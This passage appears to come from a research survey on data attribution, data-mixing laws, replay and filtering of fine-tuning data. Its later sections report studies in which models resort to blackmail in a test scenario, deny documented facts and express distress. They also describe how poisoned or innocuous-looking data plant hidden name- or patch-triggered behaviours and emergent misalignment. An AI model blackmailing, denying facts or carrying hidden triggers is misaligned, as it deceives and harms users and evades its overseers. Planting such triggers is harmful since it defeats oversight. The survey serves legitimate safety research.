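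Part of the error in other methods comes from assuming the wrong optimiser. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many formulas assume plain gradient descent, while most language models are trained with AdamW. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between the formulas' predictions and the results of actual retraining from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2 1B at a low learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at a higher one.

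Repetition can also make it harder to trace a fact to the documents that state it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned models on invented facts and checked whether influence methods could find the documents that stated them. One widely used method, TRAK, found about 90% of these documents when each fact appeared once, and fewer than 10% when it appeared in 50 documents.

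One reason is that the usual loss gives a token with probability p a gradient proportional to 1 − p. Once the model predicts a fact with probability 0.99, the documents it learned that fact from have almost no gradient left. Yu and colleagues divided out this factor and tested the new rankings by removing the top documents from an existing benchmark and retraining with eight seeds. Accuracy fell by 40% with the corrected version of TRAK, compared with 8% with the original.

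Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the training sentences with the most influence on a model's grasp of a grammatical pattern contain that pattern. They first trained models with and without all the sentences that showed the pattern. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative context, removing these sentences lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The model had therefore learned the pattern mainly from those sentences. Yet at most about half of the ten most influential sentences for each test contained the pattern. Many of the others had something related, such as the negation alone.

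The results were weaker for facts, where at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both the subject and the answer. Influence functions can therefore suggest which property of a dataset matters, but confirming it requires retraining. Scores are also specific to one saved version of a model, so scores from different versions are not comparable (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026).

### Intervening on the proposed structure

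Even if the data cause the effect, the effect may not depend on the proposed circuit or activation direction. A correlation between overlap and damage is not enough to show that it does. For example, if datasets with long answers tend to use larger circuits and also change the weights more, pairs that include such a dataset will have both more overlap and more damage, even if the damage occurs in components outside the overlap.

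The pairs are also not independent. With ten datasets, a single unusually destructive one affects nine of the 90 cells. A permutation test, like the one used for subliminal learning, can account for this if it shuffles the dataset names instead of the individual cells.

Intervening on the components is a stronger test. The table lists four common interventions and the result each should produce if the shared structure causes the effect.

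| Intervention | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Freeze the components while training on the source data | The effect on the target task does not appear |
| Remove the components' output, or a direction, while the trained model answers | The effect disappears |
| Add the trained components' output, or a direction, to the original model | The effect appears |
| Reset the components to their values before training | The effect disappears |

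Each experiment needs a comparison with random components, because almost any large intervention changes a model's scores. The random set should contain the same number of components in each layer as the proposed set, and ideally components that training changed by a similar amount. Otherwise the proposed set may affect scores more only because it lies in important layers or changed more during training.

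Researchers also have to check that the model still learns the source task. If freezing the shared components prevents the model from learning anything, the target score will stay the same. Removing the persona subspace during training had this problem.

The interventions can give different results because training can change how a model uses a component without changing the component itself. In that case, freezing the component would have no effect, but removing its output would. Resetting weights in the cellular automata experiments showed where the model had stored something useful, but not what those weights computed.

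### A worked design

Suppose researchers claim that training on computer programs helps a model follow stories. In the programs, the code sets a variable to 3 and later changes it to 7. In the stories, Ana puts a key in a drawer and later moves it to a basket. The researchers propose that training on the programs improves a few attention heads that find a variable's latest value, and that the model uses the same heads to find the key's latest location.

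1. Train six models on the programs and six on matched programs in which no variable ever changes. Keep the length, vocabulary and answer format the same. If σ is 1 point and the two groups average 64 and 60 on the stories, the gain of 4 points is 6.9 standard errors.
2. Repeat the training with 25%, 50% and 75% of the programs containing a change, and once more with the correct answers swapped between programs. The gain should grow with the share and disappear with the swapped answers.
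3. Give the starting model a good prompt with several solved stories. If it also scores 64, training only elicited an existing skill. Invented people and objects make it unlikely that the model remembers the test stories from pretraining.
4. Use half of the stories to choose the heads in the starting model, before looking at any trained model, and use the other half for testing. Then repeat the first step with those heads frozen, and again with random heads frozen.
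5. In the six original models trained on the programs, reset the chosen heads and compare the result with 99 random sets. This is affordable because resetting needs no new training. If the choice of heads made no difference, the chosen set would lower the score more than all 99 others only about 1% of the time.

The main result of the fourth step is how much freezing the heads reduces the gain. This reduction is calculated from four group averages, so its standard error is √(4/6), or 0.82 points. If the frozen groups score 61 and 60, the gain falls from 4 points to 1, a reduction of 3 points, or 3.7 standard errors. The claim would have good support if freezing random heads left the gain near 4 points and all the models trained on the original programs had learned those programs equally well.

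The researchers should decide in advance what would refute the claim. They might require the chosen heads to account for at least half of the gain, which is 2 points. Suppose the frozen groups score 63.8 and 60. The gain has then shrunk by only 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 1.8. The interval excludes 2 points, so the claim that training works mainly by improving these heads is wrong, even though the programs do help with the stories. If the gain were just as large with swapped answers, the mistake would be the earlier assumption that the model had learned to track changing values from the programs at all.

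## Choosing the proportions of training data

The shares of a data mixture must add up to 100%, so a developer who increases one dataset has to reduce another, and either change may affect several tasks. Training a full-sized model on each of many mixtures would cost too much, so researchers train small models on a range of mixtures, fit a formula to the results and use it to choose a mixture for the large model.

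### A mixing law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, predict the loss on text from domain i with

loss on domain i = c_i + k_i exp(Σ_j t_ij r_j)

Here r_j is the share of dataset j, and t_ij is its effect on domain i, where a lower value means the dataset helps more. c_i is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove, and k_i scales the rest.

Suppose a developer has code, books and web text, and small training runs have given these values:

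| Loss on | c | k | t for code | t for books | t for web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.0 | 2.0 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| Books | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Web text | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

With 20% code, 40% books and 40% web text, the exponent for code is −4 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 = −1.2, and the loss on code is 1.0 + 2.0 × 0.30 = 1.60. In the next table, books stay at 40% and code replaces web text.

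| Share of code | Share of web text | Loss on code | Loss on books | Loss on web text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 1.60 | 3.00 | 2.95 | 2.52 |
| 40% | 20% | 1.33 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 2.48 |
| 60% | 0% | 1.18 | 3.10 | 3.21 | 2.50 |

Increasing the share of code always improves performance on code and worsens it on the other two domains. The first 20 percentage points of added code lower the average loss, but the next 20 raise it, because the second increase helps performance on code less and hurts performance on web text more.

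Only the differences between values within a row have a fixed meaning. Because the shares add up to 1, subtracting 0.5 from all three values in the books row and raising k from 0.5 to 0.82 gives exactly the same predictions, but changes code's value from 0.5 to zero. The law can therefore show that code is worse for books than web text is, but not that code is harmful in itself. The correlations between code and benchmark scores in Fan and colleagues' study had the same ambiguity.

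Ye and colleagues trained models on 32 mixtures of GitHub code, books and web text. They fitted the law to 24 of the mixtures and used it to predict the losses for the other eight, with an average error of about 0.04 on code and less than 0.01 on books and web text. In a version with five domains, most datasets mainly affected their own domain, although dialogue helped with internet text, and symbolic data (code and mathematics) conflicted with prose. They also used models with 70 to 410 million parameters to choose a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model. The larger model matched the final performance of one trained on the default mixture after 73% as many training steps.

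This works only if the fitted values are accurate. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu et al., 2024) attributes the inconsistent results of earlier mixing methods to inaccurate values. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray et al., 2026) studied how to get more accurate values during the development of the Olmo 3 models. It found that the number of small runs needed grows in proportion to the number of datasets, and it settled on three runs per dataset plus three, or 75 runs for 24 datasets.

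They also limited the mixture to at most four passes over any dataset, which earlier work had found does little harm. A dataset of 2 billion tokens can therefore fill at most 8% of a 100-billion-token run, even if the law gives it a larger share.

### Shared basics and separate specialities

The exponential law describes how losses change but not why. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) derive a different law by assuming that all domains share the most common skills, such as basic grammar and arithmetic, while each domain has its own rare ones. In their account, a model learns the shared skills whatever the mixture, then divides its remaining capacity among the specialised skills.

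If the model learns the x_i most common skills of domain i, the skills it has not learned add c_i x_i^(−b_i) to the loss on that domain, where b_i describes how quickly the skills become rarer. Training chooses the x_i that minimise the average over the mixture,

Σ r_i c_i x_i^(−b_i)

subject to the limit on total capacity. Suppose there are two domains, all the constants are 1, and the model has room for 90 specialised skills. The solution divides the room in proportion to the square roots of the shares. An even mixture gives each domain 45 skills, while an 80/20 mixture gives them 60 and 30. The loss on the second domain rises from 1/45 to 1/30 because it gets less room, even though nothing in the two datasets conflicts. This resembles the competition for width in Huang and colleagues' model.

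Capacity alone would make the choice of mixture trivial. A developer who cared equally about two domains should always train on equal amounts of each, but in practice the best training mixture often differs from the mixture of tasks that matter. Dai and Zheng therefore add a term for the noise that comes from seeing a limited number of examples:

loss on domain i ≈ c_i x_i^(−b_i) + A_i (D r_i)^(−a_i) + E_i

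D is the total number of training tokens, A_i and a_i describe how hard the domain is to learn from examples, and E_i is the loss that remains regardless. The new term shifts the best proportions towards harder domains. For example, if capacity were unlimited and two equally important domains both had a_i = 1, but one had A_i = 4 and the other A_i = 1, the best shares would be 67% for the first and 33% for the second.

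Dai and Zheng tested the law on 64 existing models, each with 1 billion parameters and a different mixture of 17 domains. On mixtures left out of the fitting, the law's average relative error was 1.53%, compared with 6.99% for the exponential law and 2.21% for the best earlier formula. It also has only 85 values to fit, compared with 323 and 595 for the other two.

The advantage over the exponential law is smaller in absolute terms, with an average error of 0.034 against 0.059. The exponential law may also have had too few mixtures to fit its 19 values per domain. *Olmix* compared types of formula by the downstream performance of the mixtures they recommended, and a version of the exponential law did best overall. The ranking also changed with the number of small runs.

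The good fit is surprising because the theory leaves out specialised transfer. It assumes, for example, that code data cannot teach a rare skill that also helps with mathematics. Some overlap may not matter much for predicting loss, since in simulations the error stayed low even when domains shared 40% of their rare skills. But the theory predicts loss only on the training domains, and a benchmark may depend on a few shared skills that hardly affect the average loss.

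### Synergy coefficients from existing models

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, estimated transfer to benchmarks without training any models at first. They collected 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, sorted their pretraining data into eight domains and scored them on 11 benchmarks. For each benchmark they fitted

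loss = L_∞ + A N^(−α) + B D^(−β) Π_k (r_k D)^(−γ_k r_k)

The first three factors and exponents follow an ordinary scaling law, in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D increase. The final product adjusts for the mixture. A positive γ_k, which they call synergy, means loss falls faster when more of the tokens come from domain k. If a domain supplies 20% of 50 billion tokens and its γ is 0.1, its factor is (10 billion)^(−0.02), or about 0.63, which cuts the data-dependent part of the loss by 37%.

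For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the estimated coefficients were 1.34 for mathematics, 0.47 for code and −0.90 for books. The formula explained 92% of the variation in HumanEval results among models not used to fit it, compared with 41% for a formula that did not include the mixture.

A second version adds coefficients for pairs of domains that are more useful together than separately. The largest were for code with science and code with mathematics, but the extra coefficients hardly improved the predictions. The median share of variation explained across benchmarks rose from 90.6% to 91.2%, while the mean fell slightly.

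These are associations across models that other people trained, and the shares of different domains in the training mixtures do not vary independently. Two combinations of domains account for 95% of the variation in these shares, and books, science and legal text tend to rise and fall together. Thirty of the models come from a project that deliberately removed some kinds of data, which helps, but separating the effects of different domains is still hard. Mathematics never made up more than a few percent of any mixture, so these results don't cover what happens at 50%.

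Hamidieh and colleagues therefore trained new models on the mixtures that the formula rated best and worst for three benchmarks. Each of these mixtures was 50% one domain, 40% a second and 2% each of the other five. For HumanEval, the predicted best mixture was mostly mathematics and code, and the predicted worst was mostly books and encyclopedia text. The table shows the loss on correct answers in bits per byte, where lower is better. The balanced mixture had equal shares of all seven domains.

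| Benchmark | Model size | Predicted best | Balanced | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 30 million | 1.110 | 1.268 | 1.503 |
| | 150 million | 0.721 | 0.868 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 30 million | 1.779 | 1.818 | 1.935 |
| | 150 million | 1.402 | 1.643 | 1.591 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 30 million | 1.513 | 1.451 | 1.551 |
| | 150 million | 1.324 | 1.366 | 1.365 |

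The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons. Because the researchers set these mixtures themselves, differences between model families cannot explain the results. The HumanEval gaps are large, although most people would have guessed that training on code and mathematics helps with programming more than training on books. The best mixture for GSM8K was less obvious because it combined mathematics with encyclopedia text.

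The balanced mixture did not always score between the predicted best and worst mixtures. It scored higher than the predicted best on IFEval for the smaller model, and lower than the predicted worst on GSM8K for the larger model. The IFEval gaps of about 0.04 may also be within the noise floor, which the published results do not give. The coefficients can therefore identify some very good and very bad mixtures, but they are less reliable for finer choices. The test used only the single-domain coefficients, so the pairwise synergies remain untested.

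### Learning a task and helping another

A developer might prefer data from which a model is still learning quickly. Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, tested whether such data also help with programming. Ordinary Python code made up 70% of every mixture, and only the remaining 30% varied. It came from three sources:

- OpenCodeInstruct, a collection of programming requests and answers
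- 12 "curated" artificial tasks related to programming, such as predicting the output of a short program
- 15 artificial tasks from earlier research, such as copying a sequence or closing brackets

Rubin called a task teachable if the loss on it fell further in runs that included more of it. Each task appeared in nine runs. Of the 27 tasks, 14 passed a permutation test at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce one or two. Ten of the 12 curated tasks passed, but only 4 of the 15 from earlier research did. After correction for multiple comparisons, six curated tasks and two from earlier research remained.

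All the models then received the same fine-tuning on OpenCodeInstruct. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems they solved at least once in 20 attempts, for mixtures of the curated tasks and OpenCodeInstruct.

| Curated tasks (share of the varied 30%) | OpenCodeInstruct | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 15.9% |
| 75% | 25% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 20.7% |
| 25% | 75% | 22.6% |
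| 0% | 100% | 19.5% |

A model trained only on the ordinary Python code solved 16.5%. The curated tasks were easier to learn than the other artificial family, but filling the whole slice with them gave no benefit. A smaller amount seemed to help when OpenCodeInstruct filled the rest of the slice.

The peak at 22.6% is only five problems above the result for OpenCodeInstruct alone, so its exact position is uncertain. OpenCodeInstruct also had an advantage because the fine-tuning used the same data. The experiment compared too few families to establish a general relationship between teachability and transfer, but it shows that high teachability is not enough to ensure transfer.

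The exponential law cannot produce this peak for a single domain, because its predicted loss only rises, only falls or stays the same along any line between two mixtures. A peak is possible if HumanEval covers several hidden domains, each with its own curve. Ye and colleagues use a weighted sum of curves for test data of unknown composition, and developers need something similar to model a source that helps only in moderate amounts.

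Rubin also tried an automatic scheduler that gives more weight to data on which it predicts loss will fall fastest in the near future. In all three runs where it could change the shares of the sources, it cut OpenCodeInstruct to below 5% of the varied slice within 5,000 steps. The resulting models scored 2.4 to 11.0 points lower on HumanEval than models with the same starting mixtures held fixed. In longer runs, the scheduler began to raise OpenCodeInstruct's share again after about 90,000 steps, but the scored models had stopped training at 60,000.

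### From small models to large ones

All these methods rely on small models to some extent. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) identifies the central assumption as rank invariance, meaning that mixtures keep roughly the same order from best to worst as models grow. *RegMix*, a method based on this assumption, used very small models to choose a mixture for a model 1,000 times larger. The model trained on that mixture performed best among 64 models of the larger size trained on different mixtures.

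*Olmix* found that using 1-million-parameter models to choose mixtures for 1-billion-parameter models is risky. The two sizes' rankings of mixtures had a correlation of only 0.73, compared with above 0.89 when the smaller models had at least 15 million parameters. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny models are especially unreliable for hard targets such as mathematics and code, because they have not trained enough to make progress on them. Even when the rank correlation is high, small and large models may agree mostly about which mixtures are bad and rank the best few differently.

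The ranking of data mixtures might change somewhat with model size, because a coefficient in a mixing law can combine the effects of competition for capacity and shared skills. Competition should weaken as models get wider, but a shared skill may stay useful. A coefficient fitted on small models could therefore exaggerate the harm a dataset does in a large model and underestimate its best share of the training data.

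In a limited check, Hamidieh and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the models above 1 billion parameters, and the 13 largest significant coefficients all kept their signs. The harm from science data on ARC-Challenge, a science test, shrank from −0.54 to −0.18, but the harm from encyclopedia text on HellaSwag hardly changed (−0.76 to −0.75). So the direction of an effect may carry over to larger models better than its size, and some interference remains at these scales.

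In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) found that the best mixture changes with model size. They trained small, medium and large models on mathematics and general knowledge. The loss on mathematics fell 2.4 times as much from the small model to the large one as from the small to the medium. For knowledge the ratio was 4.3, so knowledge benefited relatively more from the last increase in size. Their law accounts for both model size and mixture. As models grow, it recommends a larger share of knowledge data and smaller shares of mathematics and code.

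They fitted the law to models with up to 7 billion parameters, 150 million of them active per token, and tested the mixture chosen with it on a model about eight times larger in both total and active parameters. The mixture's weighted average score on seven benchmarks was 53.2%, compared with 51.4% for a mixture chosen on small models with no adjustment for size and 51.9% for one chosen with the exponential law. However, mixtures chosen with two older laws scored higher on both mathematics tests.

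Dai and Zheng's law also adjusts for model size. Using results from models with 122 million parameters, it gave a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model. That mixture outperformed the one that was best for the smaller models, and matched one from an earlier law fitted to larger models, including some of the target size. An adjustment may matter less when the models are closer in size. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture chosen on an 8-billion-parameter model beat a manually tuned one on a 16-billion-parameter model. If a developer has enough compute, fitting a law at several sizes directly indicates whether the coefficients are changing.

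### Replaying old data

When training continues from an existing model, the new mixture can include the earlier data. This is called replay, and it limits forgetting. Ye and colleagues continued training a 70-million-parameter model on Python code mixed with its original data. They used four mixtures to predict the share of Python at which the loss on the original data would be the same after training as before, and a training run confirmed the prediction.

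Each replayed example either takes the place of a new one or makes training longer. To keep the same number of new examples, a replay share of ρ requires 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, which is 1.25 times as many at 20% and twice as many at 50%.

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, tried to spend the replay budget only where the model was forgetting. Before each step, their method scores a pool of new and old texts:

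- For a new text, the score is the current loss minus the loss of a reference model already trained on the new domain. This estimates how much is left to learn.
- For an old text, the score is the current loss minus the original model's loss, which measures forgetting.

The model then trains on the half of the pool with the highest scores. Suppose a new text has a loss of 2.6 and a reference loss of 2.3, while an old text's loss has risen from 2.0 to 2.05. The new text scores 0.30 and the old text scores 0.05, so the new text ranks higher. Once the new text's loss has fallen to 2.32, its score is only 0.02, and the old text ranks higher.

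A 12-billion-parameter model trained on legal text learned the new domain as well with this method as with a fixed 10% replay share, but its loss on general text rose by 0.071 with this method and by 0.125 with the fixed share. Both methods used the same number of training tokens, but the new method took more compute because it also requires training the reference model and scoring twice as many texts as it uses. Its advantage on capability tests was smaller for Qwen models, whose original data are not public, so the team had to replay another model's data.

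Replay can even improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing web text into the second stage lowered the loss on the new task as much as using up to 1.87 times as much new data would have. They shortened the first stage to keep the total number of steps the same, so extra training does not explain the gain. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports a similar effect and suggests that the old data reduce overfitting to a small fine-tuning set.

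The benefit of replay depended on how much of the new material the model had already seen. When Kotha and Liang moved 75% of the target data into the first stage of training, replay no longer helped. They also tested 8-billion-parameter models on tasks that were probably rare in pretraining, where replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and answers to questions in Basque by 2%. For these tasks, some replay may be worth the extra compute even if the developer does not mind the model forgetting. If only one old skill matters, briefly retraining on it afterwards, as Ding and colleagues did for mathematics, may take less compute than replaying general data throughout.

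## Filtering and combining fine-tuning data

When a model picks up an unwanted trait during supervised fine-tuning, deleting the examples that show the trait and retraining may not remove it, because an example's effect depends on the rest of the dataset and on which model wrote the answers. Developers often use one model to write the fine-tuning answers for another.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most safety-related traits of Google's Gemini models come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. Even so, filtering the fine-tuning data was surprisingly ineffective at removing these traits.

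### Three traits in Gemini

In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), Josh Engels and Neel Nanda studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed distress when a user kept saying it was wrong. It doubted that the year was really 2026 when summarising documents from that year. In a highly artificial test scenario, it also resorted to blackmail. They considered seven reasons why a trait might survive filtering:

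1. The filter misses very mild versions of the trait.
2. The remaining answers carry the trait invisibly, as in subliminal learning.
3. The data teach the model that it is Gemini, and it then behaves as pretraining text led it to expect Gemini to behave.
4. The remaining answers still suggest the kind of assistant that would have the trait.
5. The data do not cover the test situation, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining.
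6. The prompts cause the trait, whatever the answers are.
7. Pretraining has fixed the trait so firmly that any fine-tuning would bring it out.

To narrow these down, they fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo 3, an open model, and changed only the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fine-tuned model still blackmailed and doubted the date. With Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models, it largely did neither, so the answers must have made the difference. Distress was an exception, because it fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on which model wrote the answers.

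The pair then looked for the answers responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and in 540 one of them involved role-play. The date prompts had the following effects on date confusion, and the role-play prompts had the same effects on blackmail:

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
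| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Present |

Replacing the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. An answer that accepts a 2026 date directly trains the model not to doubt it. With the prompts deleted, the model's behaviour with dates has to come from the rest of its training, in which it still learned to imitate Gemini.

Google DeepMind did not find out which of the remaining answers carried the traits, or whether they did so through a general persona or milder forms of the same behaviour. The three traits responded differently to the same changes, so a single "Gemini-like" trait is unlikely to explain them all. The teacher and student had different starting weights, which makes subliminal learning less likely, though Tang and colleagues' results show that this does not rule it out. Blackmail was especially easy to transfer,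 increasing when Gemini answered just 89 prompts from a safety dataset and Olmo supplied the other answers.

### Deleting and rewriting in open models

In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) repeated the blackmail experiment with open models. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed nearly every time in the test, and the student was a Nemotron model from a different developer. In both trained versions with changed role-play prompts, the change affected only 844 of 20,000 prompts.

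| Training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to all prompts | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

The effect also depended on the student model. When Conmy trained the base version of Qwen3.5-9B on Gemma's answers, the resulting model blackmailed at most 1% of the time.

A second experiment used Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher. On questions about topics that are politically sensitive in China, Qwen denied about 44% of the documented facts. The student, a small Llama model, denied about 1% before training and about 35% after training on Qwen's answers. A filter had removed the answers it flagged as sensitive, but it flagged only four of 20,000. Conmy then added 660 questions about China. The student denied 48% of the facts when trained with Qwen's answers to these questions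 and about 5% when trained with a more honest model's answers.

Stricter filtering did little to reduce a student's distress. Removing 1,988 answers instead of 1,011 lowered its average distress score from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10, and the ranges across seeds overlapped. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma but left it just as distressed, so in this case the distress did not come from believing it was Gemma.

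### Clean data that brings out a trait

Adding harmless data can also create a trait that neither part of the mixture produces alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on 5,000 of these "poisoned" examples, which contain only numbers, never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 "clean" lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A student trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt contained the name Michael, and never otherwise.

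Longer training does not explain this. A student trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps never used German, and one trained on 20 times as many poisoned lists used it at most 4.0% of the time. When the total stayed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all were poisoned or all were clean.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, answered with names that have been out of use since the 19th century. After training on these, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's unrelated questions in a 19th-century style 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names still in use, raised the rate to 71.9%. The model that scored the answers was lenient, so the increase is more informative than either rate.

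The third setting was a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The team added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. When the team put the patch on test images of those four digits, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled 0s to 4s without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%. In this setting, clean data therefore strengthened the patch's effect only when it resembled the poisoned images.

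### How contrast changes what the model learns

In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the student could link German to either one. Clarke and colleagues describe the choice with ridge regression, which fits the data while penalising large changes from the starting model. Let t be the part of the trait that the student links to the task and m the part that it links to the name. If the full trait counts as 1, the student minimises

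n_p (1 − t − m)² + n_c t² + a t² + c m²

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The first term is the error on poisoned examples, which should show the trait, and the second is the error on clean examples, which should not. The last two terms are the penalties. The team assumes a is much smaller than c because a model represents the task far more strongly than a name, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change.

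Suppose a = 1, c = 20 and there are 40 poisoned examples. Without clean data, linking the whole trait to the task costs 1, and linking it to the name costs 20. With 199 clean examples, the task explanation also predicts German in 199 places where there is none, so its cost rises to 200 while the cost of the name explanation stays at 20. The best solution divides the trait between them:

m = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

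| Clean examples | Linked to the task (t) | Linked to the name (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 19 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 199 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but not the number task, so only m affects the answer. More clean data cannot raise m above 0.67, because 40 poisoned examples give only limited evidence about the name. If the clean data differ from the poisoned data, n_c in the formula becomes q n_c, where q ranges from 1 for the same kind of prompt to 0 for unrelated prompts. At q = 0, clean data have no effect on m. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions did bring the rate back to zero.

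Activation measurements partly support this account. The instruction to answer in German shifted the original model's activations at one late layer by 736 units. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, activations moved 100 units in the German direction for prompts with Michael's name and 51 for prompts with other names. In the student trained on the mixture, they moved 600 units in that direction for prompts with Michael's name and hardly at all for the others.

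The formula also wrongly predicts that poisoned examples alone will never have much effect, however many there are. Gemma 3 4B learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. The formula doesn't account for the optimiser either, and Gemma never learned the German behaviour when trained with plain gradient descent.

Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect with examples of undesirable behaviour. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time in the context where the examples had appeared, compared with 4% before training. When the training data also included ordinary examples, the rate rose to 16% in that context but stayed low in ordinary conversations. A safety test of a model trained only on the undesirable examples would therefore have revealed little wrong with those examples.

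### Scoring examples by their predicted effect

Developers can score each fine-tuning example by its predicted effect on the model, rather than looking for examples that visibly show a trait. LESS, a common method of this kind, uses the cosine similarity between the gradient of a candidate example and the gradients of a few examples of the target task. Developers can select high-scoring examples to teach a skill, or remove them if the target is a behaviour they want to avoid.

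Another approach uses activations. Let v be the average change in activations that training causes on prompts that bring out the behaviour, scaled to length 1. A training example's score is how far its own activations moved in that direction:

activation score = v · (h_after(x) − h_before(x))

If v is (0.6, 0.8), an example whose activations shifted by (0.5, 0.1) scores 0.38. One that shifted by (0.4, −0.3) scores zero, although its activations moved about as far.

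Rosser and Lee (2026) compared several scoring methods with random deletion. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each scoring method then removed the 6,000 examples with the highest scores.

| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
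| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a classifier trained on activations) | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Filtering with influence functions removed more of the bad examples than filtering with activation shift, but left twice as much misalignment. Some bad examples may contribute more to misalignment than others, although some of the gap could come from variation between training runs.

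The same methods mostly failed on ordinary fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users their feelings are valid. Removing the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples generally worked no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model tell users their feelings are valid any less often. Deleting the bold markers from the training data did not make the model use less bold text.

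Refusing harmful requests was the exception, since removing examples did reduce it. Training only on programming problems brought out the other behaviours to some degree, but not refusal. Adding back the examples that the methods had linked to refusal restored it. The model had probably learned most of these behaviours from assistant-like text before fine-tuning, so almost any examples of an assistant at work could elicit them. Filtering worked somewhat better when fine-tuning started from an earlier version of Olmo that had not been trained on that text. These were small LoRA runs on 1% of the full fine-tuning data, so the results of a full run might differ.

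A method based on activations worked in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri. They studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers. This training had made OLMo 2 7B more willing to comply with harmful requests that also specified a format or length. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's, then compared the result with the change in the model's answers from before to after training.

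Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 378,000 reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than random removal, LESS or a language-model judge did, but LESS and the judge did better for the smallest removals. Excluding the cost of building the direction, scoring the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge.

This may have worked better than filtering in Olmo 3 for two reasons. The behaviour concerned refusal, the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter. The paired answers also shared a prompt, so subtracting one from the other removed much of what was irrelevant. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the selected pairs gave a 78% reduction, more than deleting the pairs did, but slightly lowered mathematics scores. Training against the behaviour was more effective than removing examples of it, as in the Gemini experiments.

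Filtering has had more success at removing knowledge and skills during pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models trained on filtered data were also easier to teach to refuse than unfiltered models. A model may be able to infer a manner of speaking from almost any conversation, but specialist knowledge is harder to infer when the data never mention it.

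### Selecting examples for a skill

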